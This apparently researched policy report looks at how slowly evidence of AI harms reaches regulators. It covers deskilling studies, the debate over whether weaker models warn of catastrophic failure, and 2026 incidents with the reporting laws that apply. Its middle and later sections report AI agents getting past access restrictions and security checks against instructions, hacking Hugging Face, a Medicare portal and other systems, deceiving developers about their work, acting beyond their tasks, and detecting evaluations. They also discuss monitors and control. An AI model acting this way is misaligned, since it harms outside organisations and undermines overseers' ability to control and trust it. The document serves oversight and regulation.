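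Both findings could be true. The Danish study mainly compared workers who used chatbots with workers who didn't. If employers respond to AI by leaving junior posts empty, the people they never hire don't appear among the users, and the pay of existing staff might not change. Denmark and the United States also differ in how easily firms shed workers. A regulator who wants an early sign of harm to beginners should therefore look at hiring by age, not average earnings.

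The table gives the time from the arrival of each product to the first public result.

| Study | Product and arrival | First result | Interval | Period of use studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Colonoscopy tool installed, late 2021 | August 2025 | 44 months | 3 months |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4, March 2023 | July 2024 | 16 months | Four sessions |
| Google and Fab AI | Gemini's tutoring feature, August 2025 | May 2026 | 9 months | 8 weeks |
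| Oreopoulos and Low | Khanmigo, March 2023 | August 2026 | 41 months | Two school years |
| Liu and colleagues | ChatGPT, November 2022 | October 2026 | 46 months | University courses |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | ChatGPT, November 2022 | May 2025 | 29 months | About two years |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ChatGPT, November 2022 | August 2025 | 33 months | Under three years |

The quickest result came from a company testing its own product. Outsiders can also be quick if the data already exist, as the payroll study shows. Its data ran to July 2025, and the paper came out the next month. Most of the 33 months it took were spent waiting for a pattern that stood out from the ordinary ups and downs in hiring.

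### The precedent of social media

Researchers were much slower with social media. Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and spread from one American college to another over the next two years. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this staggered arrival to compare colleges that had Facebook with those that didn't yet, and found that the site had worsened students' mental health. Their paper came out in 2022, though the student surveys they used had ended in 2008. Researchers can't repeat the method with ChatGPT, because it reached every college at once.

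Amy Orben of Cambridge and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell explain the general pattern in a 2025 article in *Science*. Technology companies leave much of the safety research to independent scientists, who lack money and access to data, according to the University of Cambridge's summary. Good evidence on what causes harm then comes late or never, so governments struggle to regulate and the companies have even less reason to pay for research. Matias adds that products change daily or weekly, so a study "can be out of date by the time it is completed".

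They propose public registries where people can report harm, similar to the crash records used to make cars safer. Existing records, such as death registers, could also include whether AI was involved. Reporting would work better for a chatbot that encouraged someone's delusions than for a gradual loss of skill, since a doctor who overlooks an adenoma doesn't know there is anything to report.

Their other main proposal, "minimum viable evidence", suits slow harms better. A panel of experts or affected people would decide how much evidence is enough to start testing remedies, and researchers would test them while still investigating the harm. If a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests, the threshold would fall, so the company would gain less from doing so. A lower threshold will also produce more false alarms, which matter less when the remedy is easy to withdraw.

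In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest studying particular design choices instead of asking whether social media is harmful overall. Governments are unlikely to abolish it, so an overall verdict gives them little to act on. The Turkish trial shows the advantage of this approach for AI. By comparing two chatbots, Bastani and colleagues found both a harm and a promising remedy.

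### Early indicators

Regulators who can't wait for the final outcome need something they can measure now that predicts it. The adenoma detection rate is a good proxy because researchers have checked it against later cancers. In a study of more than 300,000 colonoscopies in California, each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk that the patient later developed colorectal cancer. If that relationship also held when a doctor's own rate changed, the 6-point fall in Poland would imply about 20% more such cancers (1/0.97⁶ ≈ 1.20).

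That may be too pessimistic. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed in the Polish clinics, so the doctors may mainly have missed small adenomas. But there were too few advanced adenomas to rule out a substantial change in either direction.

Relying on a proxy without checking it against the outcome it stands for can cause deaths. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but when researchers finally compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

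The problem is that a treatment can affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy. If a treatment changes the proxy by *a*, and each unit of the proxy changes the outcome by *b*, then

true effect = *a* × *b* + *c*,

where *c* is the effect by every other route. A regulator who relies on the proxy sees only *a* × *b*. Suppose AI raises homework marks by 10 points, and each extra point has in the past gone with half a point more in the exam. The proxy predicts a gain of 5 points. If pupils also practise less because AI does the work, and this costs them 8 points, their exam marks actually fall by 3.

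Something like this happened in the Turkish trial, where the plain chatbot raised practice grades but lowered later scores. Practice grades may have been a good guide to learning until pupils had AI. Researchers therefore need to recheck a proxy after a new technology arrives, even if they validated it beforehand.

Solozobov's experiments with about 590,000 card transactions show how hard it is to notice that a proxy has failed. Monitoring software caught every simulated change in what the transactions looked like, but none of the changes that affected only their link with fraud. Only the delayed outcomes could reveal those. A school authority that tracks homework marks would miss the same kind of change unless it also followed a sample of pupils through to supervised exams.

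### Do slow harms leave time to respond?

Discovering a harm late arguably does the least damage when the harm builds up slowly. If a skill declines by 0.02 standard deviations a year, each user loses only 0.06 standard deviations in the three years before regulators notice. If they take another year to write a rule, the loss grows by another 0.02.

The second half of this reply is sound, but the first half overlooks that slower harms take longer to detect. A trial with 1,600 people per group will probably not detect the loss until it reaches about 0.1. If the skill declines half as fast, the loss takes ten years to reach that size instead of five. Each long-term user has lost just as much by the time anyone notices, and many more people may have started using AI in the extra five years.

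This matters less if people can recover what they lost. The speed of the Polish decline is mildly encouraging, because doctors with 27 years of experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without help. Attention should be easier to restore than knowledge, but nobody tested whether the doctors recovered.

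Airline pilots have worked with automation for longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' skill at handling the controls was mostly intact, even among those who seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Practice can maintain both kinds of skill. A regulator who had tested only the handling would have concluded that automation did little harm.

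A skill is harder to restore once nobody has it. In the 2000s the US nuclear weapons agency needed more Fogbank, a classified material it had last made in the 1980s. It had kept few records of how to make it, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Relearning the process cost about $69 million and delayed the programme by at least a year. A profession that stopped training beginners could lose its skills in the same way, without noticing anything wrong while its experienced members were still working.

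Entering a weak job market can set back young workers' careers for years. Philip Oreopoulos studied Canadians who graduated during recessions and found that they started on earnings about 9% lower than other graduates and took roughly ten years to catch up. If AI is eliminating entry-level jobs in a similar way, three graduating classes had already entered that market by the time the payroll study appeared. A later rule could help the next class, but those three would already have lost earnings early in their careers.

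Hospitals could fairly easily keep doctors in practice by doing some examinations without AI, as the Polish and Japanese hospitals did for research. This would also give them a continuing record of how well their doctors work alone. Patients in those examinations might lose the benefit of the tool, so hospitals would need to keep the number small and stop if unassisted doctors missed too much. They would also have to measure detection rates before installing the tool, because they can't recover that baseline afterwards.

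## Risks from models that have not been released

Doctors and pupils can provide evidence about a released model because they have used it. Nobody outside a company has used its next model, so regulators have to judge it partly by how earlier models behaved. This works well enough for faults that weak and strong models share, such as flattery. It is much less sure to work for failures, including the worst ones, that only a far more capable model could cause.

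### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The critical try is the first time anyone runs a system capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Developers may have run thousands of weaker systems by then, but they couldn't learn from a failure at this level, because nobody would survive it.

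Yudkowsky also doubts that success with weaker systems would carry over to stronger ones. Developers can correct a model only where its mistakes are survivable, and must then hope that the same training works where they aren't. Some problems may never appear in the safe setting. For instance, a system too weak to escape human control gains nothing by trying, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what a stronger one would do.

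The gap between the two settings could also close quickly. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject published by MIRI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give the example of the board game Go, where computers went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. A developer who released one Go program a year might have had no intermediate version to learn from.

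John Wentworth, an independent researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He granted that engineers usually succeed by building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. If that works for AI, he argued, people will probably survive, so anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. These include a sudden jump in capability and a system that behaves well only while it is too weak to do otherwise.

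Wentworth thought the loop could also fail because nobody notices the problem. Training a model on human approval can make problems harder to notice, because it rewards the model for looking right. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's judgements of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

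This is a good reason for some researchers to work on hidden failures, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

### Why weaker models may still give warning

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, agreed with Yudkowsky that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. He expects experiments on weaker systems to reveal many of the hardest problems, including deception. He also expects gradual progress. In 2018 he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. That would give people time with powerful systems that were not yet overwhelming. OpenAI's belief in a "continuous" world is similar.

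A hypothetical calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's safety methods will fail on some future, dangerous model. If the methods are sound, weaker models show no serious warning signs. If they are flawed, each weaker model has a chance *q* of showing one. After five models without a warning, the probability that the methods are flawed is

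(1 − *q*)⁵ / (1 + (1 − *q*)⁵).

| Chance of a warning from each model if the methods are flawed (*q*) | Probability that the methods are flawed after five clean models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 30% | 14% |

Yudkowsky thinks *q* is close to zero for the failures that matter most, and Christiano thinks it is much higher. If Yudkowsky is right, a long record of safe releases should hardly reassure anyone.

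Developers have seen plenty of warnings, which favours Christiano's view. But when a developer responds to a warning by training the model until the bad behaviour disappears from the tests, those tests can't show whether the training removed the cause or taught the model to hide the behaviour.

Good behaviour by today's models doesn't settle the matter either, since both sides expect it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. It would be more informative to see whether milder failures in weaker models precede serious failures in stronger ones.

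### Commitments tied to tests

If developers can measure what a model can do, they don't have to wait for even a small failure. A company can promise that if a test shows a certain capability, it will stop until it has suitable safeguards.

OpenAI acted on such a promise in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. According to OpenAI, a model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after preliminary tests, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the threshold. The company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. It had no evidence that Astra had harmed anyone and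 no proof that the model was dangerous. Brundage had feared that anyone who wanted a delay would need overwhelming evidence of danger, but in this case OpenAI treated uncertainty about the model's safety as enough reason to slow down.

Such a promise depends on a test to show when it applies, and some tests have few questions left that are difficult for new models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports METR's estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval is too wide to tell whether a commitment that took effect at 24 hours would have applied.

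Companies can also withdraw their promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable when tests become outdated this quickly, but making a commitment means giving up flexibility.

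### A long-running model inside OpenAI

Much of the newest evidence on whether small failures give useful warnings comes from models the public could not use. In spring 2026 OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes behaviour that the company's tests had missed.

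In one case, staff told the model to report its results only on the company's internal messaging service. The model had also read the rules of a public benchmark, under which results were to be posted on a public website. It followed those rules, spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, and posted its work. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately bypassed a security check that had blocked it.

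OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that examines a whole session instead of judging each action alone. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught much more of the bad behaviour. The company judged everything the safeguards missed to be low in severity, and then restored limited access.

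The episode is good evidence for Christiano's view. The model's failures were fairly small, it openly described its attempt to get round the security check, and OpenAI learned something it could use. However, OpenAI could not fully undo the leak, which in this case was a useful idea about training small models. Although OpenAI quickly closed the public post, competitors had already read it, and the next six record-breaking entries to the benchmark cited the model's method.

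The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the "several weeks" since it had restored access, but it did not say how many people had used the model or for how many hours. Without those numbers, nobody can apply the rule of three. A regulator who relied on the July post would also have learned of the problem only after OpenAI had paused the model, repaired it and restored access.

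### Accidents during testing

The same month, OpenAI had a more serious failure during a cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well models can hack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) describes OpenAI's agents "going rogue" and targeting another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

In response, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then resumed that work case by case. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for the latest models the company planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown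 to the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary results on Astra.

Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous and left some other work involving tools unmonitored. The company had just learned from the long-running model that it needed to monitor whole sessions, but had not applied that lesson everywhere. For models above a certain capability, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. Staff should stop the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

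Other companies had similar accidents. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that Anthropic and Meta models had also hacked real systems, in tests linked to the same security firm, Irregular. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the tests were misconfigured.

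Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff came across a group of transcripts that the search had missed. In these they found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had therefore taken about seven months to detect it, despite having the record all along. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

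Whether the company had released the model made no difference to these victims. A regulator who starts collecting evidence on release day will miss such harms.

### A cancelled launch and a secret discovery

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems found in testing. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal interview about the model with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model did not follow instructions closely enough, was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and acted beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, only about a month after GPT-6 Astra.

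Both sides of the argument can cite this case. OpenAI noticed the problem in a model that was far from able to kill everyone, as Christiano would expect. But judging by its name, the model was a small step from its predecessor, and it still behaved markedly worse. Experience with GPT-6 Astra would have been a poor guide to its successor, and only testing the new model revealed the difference. Because OpenAI never launched GPT-6.1 Astra, ordinary users could not check OpenAI's account of the model.

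The last case concerns what models can do when they follow instructions. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while separately testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that secures the internet. The companies said the flaws did not immediately threaten the public or affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They told the US government promptly, consulted it on what to disclose, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

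If the companies had released such models without testing them or adding safeguards, the first evidence from public use might have been an attack. Keeping the models private doesn't remove the danger, because two companies found weaknesses separately and others may follow. Both companies are bringing forward their own move to the newer standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

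An earlier, smaller warning came in July, when Anthropic published a result on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US standards agency was considering. CyberScoop reports that Claude, working with a human researcher, found a mathematical shortcut that halved the scheme's effective key strength. Nobody could have predicted the later weaknesses from this result, but it did suggest that models were becoming good at this kind of work. Because the companies are withholding their discovery dates, outsiders can't tell how much time the warning gave them.

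### Why outsiders can't see internal use

In all of these cases, the public knows only what the companies or their testers chose to disclose. This is usual when a company uses a model only internally, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. A public release prompts complaints from users, studies by researchers, news coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Internal use prompts none of these, so regulators can't independently find out which models exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

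Internal models may also be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often let researchers use versions trained to comply with any request. An internal model may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental software or start training runs, which no public chatbot can do. In July 2026, a regulator who looked only at products on sale would have missed Anthropic's most capable model. The company called it Model 2, used it only internally and considered it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

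The law covers internal use only partly. As of January 2026, according to Kwon and Casper:

- The EU's AI Act seemed to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempted those developed solely for scientific research. It required a detailed report on a general-purpose model only when the model went on the market.
- California and New York required quarterly summaries of internal use, but left key terms such as "extensively" undefined and gave nobody the job of checking the summaries independently.
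- A proposed US federal law could be enforced only once a company released a system externally.

A company can also change an internal model continually, with no launch to prompt a new assessment. Under the EU rules, the company itself decides which changes are important enough to require a new assessment.

Outsiders can see more if a company gives them access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study covered four weeks. Nuclear regulators don't depend on companies for access in this way. Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

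Companies can overlook their own problems for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. Nobody at the company had noticed the gap earlier. An inspector would have had a chance to find it, but might also have missed it.

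### What tests can replace

Pre-release tests work best for measuring what a model can do. Its capabilities don't depend on how many people use it, and testers can often measure them before outsiders face any risk. Tests can also detect common behaviour in a small number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the AISI's 43 runs of a hacking challenge. That is about 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 11% to 35%.

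The figure would be a bad estimate of how often the public version misbehaves. The AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on Fable 5. Anthropic's first search of its own tests found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts. That rate is thousands of times lower, partly because many of those runs may never have reached the internet. Regulators using a test result therefore need to know the test conditions as well as the rate.

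OpenAI's usual tests missed the long-running model's failures because the company had designed the tests for shorter tasks. If a failure typically takes 20 hours to appear, a thousand attempts to find it need 20,000 hours of running time. A company can finish sooner by running the attempts in parallel, but it still has to pay for all those hours. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the evaluation.

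Tests can replace release as a source of evidence about a model, but not about the people and institutions that will use it or be affected by it. For example, no test of a model can show how large the courts' backlog is, how a criminal group will collect its money, or how well a child will write after eight years of doing homework with AI.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's reports on risk draw on both test results and experience with earlier models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of 15 July. One of the report's arguments that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely relies on this experience. The report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, experience with earlier models would be much weaker evidence. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment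 in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

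Those grounds matter more to a regulator than the rating does. Good alignment training might carry over to the next model, but developers try to make that model more capable. An assessment that relies on limited capability therefore applies only to the models METR considered, and METR published its review 14 weeks after the date the report describes.

METR could not confirm that Anthropic would notice if the risk were higher. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

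Earlier in the year, METR had relied partly on evidence from release when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. That was sensible, but the lack of major incidents in public use did not rule out a serious one before release. In January, an early version of the same model had broken into an outside organisation's systems during a test, and nobody found out until August.

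METR had much better access for its next assessment, of the risk that AI will automate AI research and speed it up beyond human control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Even with extensive private data, the company and its reviewer could disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

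The public can't easily judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this kind of evidence needs to be public, because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI and can't develop one from judgements they can't inspect. Publishing everything might speed up the race that worries her. But Anthropic's stated reason supports withholding the evidence from competitors, not from a regulator who can keep it confidential.

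## How evidence travels from a company to a regulator

Evidence can take months to reach a regulator, even when the company is willing to share it. Someone at the company has to notice that something has gone wrong, judge that it is reportable, work out which authority to tell, and send a report. Someone at the authority then has to read the report and understand it well enough to act. If each of these six steps succeeds for 80% of incidents, independently of the others, only about 26% of incidents (0.8⁶) complete all six. Making one step perfect raises this to only 33%.

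### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

The agent's task was to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked into the Medicare portal run by the agency Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California, so accounts of the date differ.

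This agent was an internal one that no customer was using, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access happened during internal training and evaluation. Regulators therefore learned nothing about a released product from the breach, but a report about a released product would have to pass through the same six steps.

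OpenAI found the breach only because its models' attack on Hugging Face in July prompted it to search billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public. It described the flaw, said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, and offered a briefing.

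Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and got to the email about 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. Its staff began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. The public learned of it on 24 September.

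| Interval | Days | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|
| Breach (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record (12 August) | 54 | OpenAI |
| Internal record to email (10 September) | 29 | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading (11 September) | 1 | Services Australia |
| First reading to confirmation (15 September) | 4 | Services Australia |
| Confirmation to central government offices (about 19 September) | 4 | Australian agencies |
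| Central offices to the public (24 September) | 5 | Australian government |
| Total | 97 | |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 97 days. It may have found the breach somewhat before 12 August, in which case detection took less time and reporting took longer.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that emailing a public mailbox was unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but conceded that sharing partial information would have been better. Services Australia needed little more than the flaw's location to start repairs. During the 29 days OpenAI spent investigating, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

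The government could also have moved faster. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the company offered a briefing.

According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. Regulators have no comparable way to find these incidents because only OpenAI has the records.

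### What the law requires

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California now requires this too, and New York will start in January 2027.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

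- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- Developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

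The fourth form is the only one that can cover a near miss, since it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, its definition of "incident" is close to California's, but developers will have much less time to report an incident.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for harm than California's law. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). If one person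 dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, the chatbot's developer may therefore have to tell the AI Office, but probably not California.

A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". Companies that sign it have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harms. They then send updates and a final report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused, so Meta has only the Act's vaguer wording to follow.

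| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force; AI Office can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred | 2 to 15 days from learning that the model was involved (code) |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
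| Near misses | Only dangerous deception of the developer | Much as in California | Mostly not covered |
| Internal use | Covered | Covered | Unclear if the model is not on the market |
| Gradual harms | Not covered | Not covered | Only if someone traces a serious harm to the model |

None of these laws works well for gradual harms. If a doctor slowly loses skill by relying on an AI tool, there is no date on which a 15-day deadline could start, and the tool's developer wouldn't know about the loss.

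The EU AI Act regulates systems according to their risk, so its weak coverage of near misses is odd. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers defined a serious incident as a harm that has happened, although other EU digital laws have a term for events that could lead to harm. Aviation regulators have learned a great deal from events in which nobody was hurt. In the United States, pilots, controllers and others send about 100,000 confidential reports a year to a system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. AI developers have no similar incentive to report a near miss.

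### Would these laws have covered the Medicare breach?

None of the three laws clearly required OpenAI to report the breach. California's law probably didn't, since nobody was hurt and the published accounts don't describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. New York's law was not yet in force. In the EU, OpenAI could have argued that reading files on an Australian statistics server caused none of the serious harms the Act lists, but the AI Office could have replied that it was a serious cybersecurity breach under the code.

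If all three laws had applied and OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August, its report would have been due on 15 August in New York, 17 August in the EU and 27 August in California. OpenAI emailed Services Australia two weeks after the last of these dates.

But the deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident or its model's part in it, so they would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach. If a company rarely checks what its agents have done, its deadline may never start. To shorten the delay before discovery, a law would have to require monitoring, such as the 30-minute alerts that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident.

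The reports would also have gone to officials in California, New York and Brussels, but none of the three laws requires those officials to warn a foreign government. Australia's data breach law wouldn't have led to a warning either, because it makes the organisation that holds the personal information responsible for reporting, and Services Australia didn't know about the breach. The most useful rule for Australia would have been a duty to tell the victim promptly. A victim can repair a flaw with very little information, but a regulator needs reports from many victims to see a pattern, so a good law would require both a quick warning to the victim and a fuller report to the regulator.

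Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting. Companies may prefer a clear rule to the criticism OpenAI has faced. A rule would also apply to competitors that currently disclose nothing.

### Who decides what is serious

A company is the first to judge whether an incident is reportable, and often nobody else can check. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, warnings come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Staff decide whether an event is a safety incident and how severe it is, investigate it, and assess whether any law requires a report. The framework covers OpenAI's publicly released models, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", when the risk comes from a model getting round oversight.

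In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and filled it with about 17,000 posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident. Constantin's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) points out that a wiki filled by agents fits neither of the EU code's main categories, security breaches and serious harm.

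The second incident involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest of the allegations. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had sent no formal report about RubyGems, though the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not the wiki incident.

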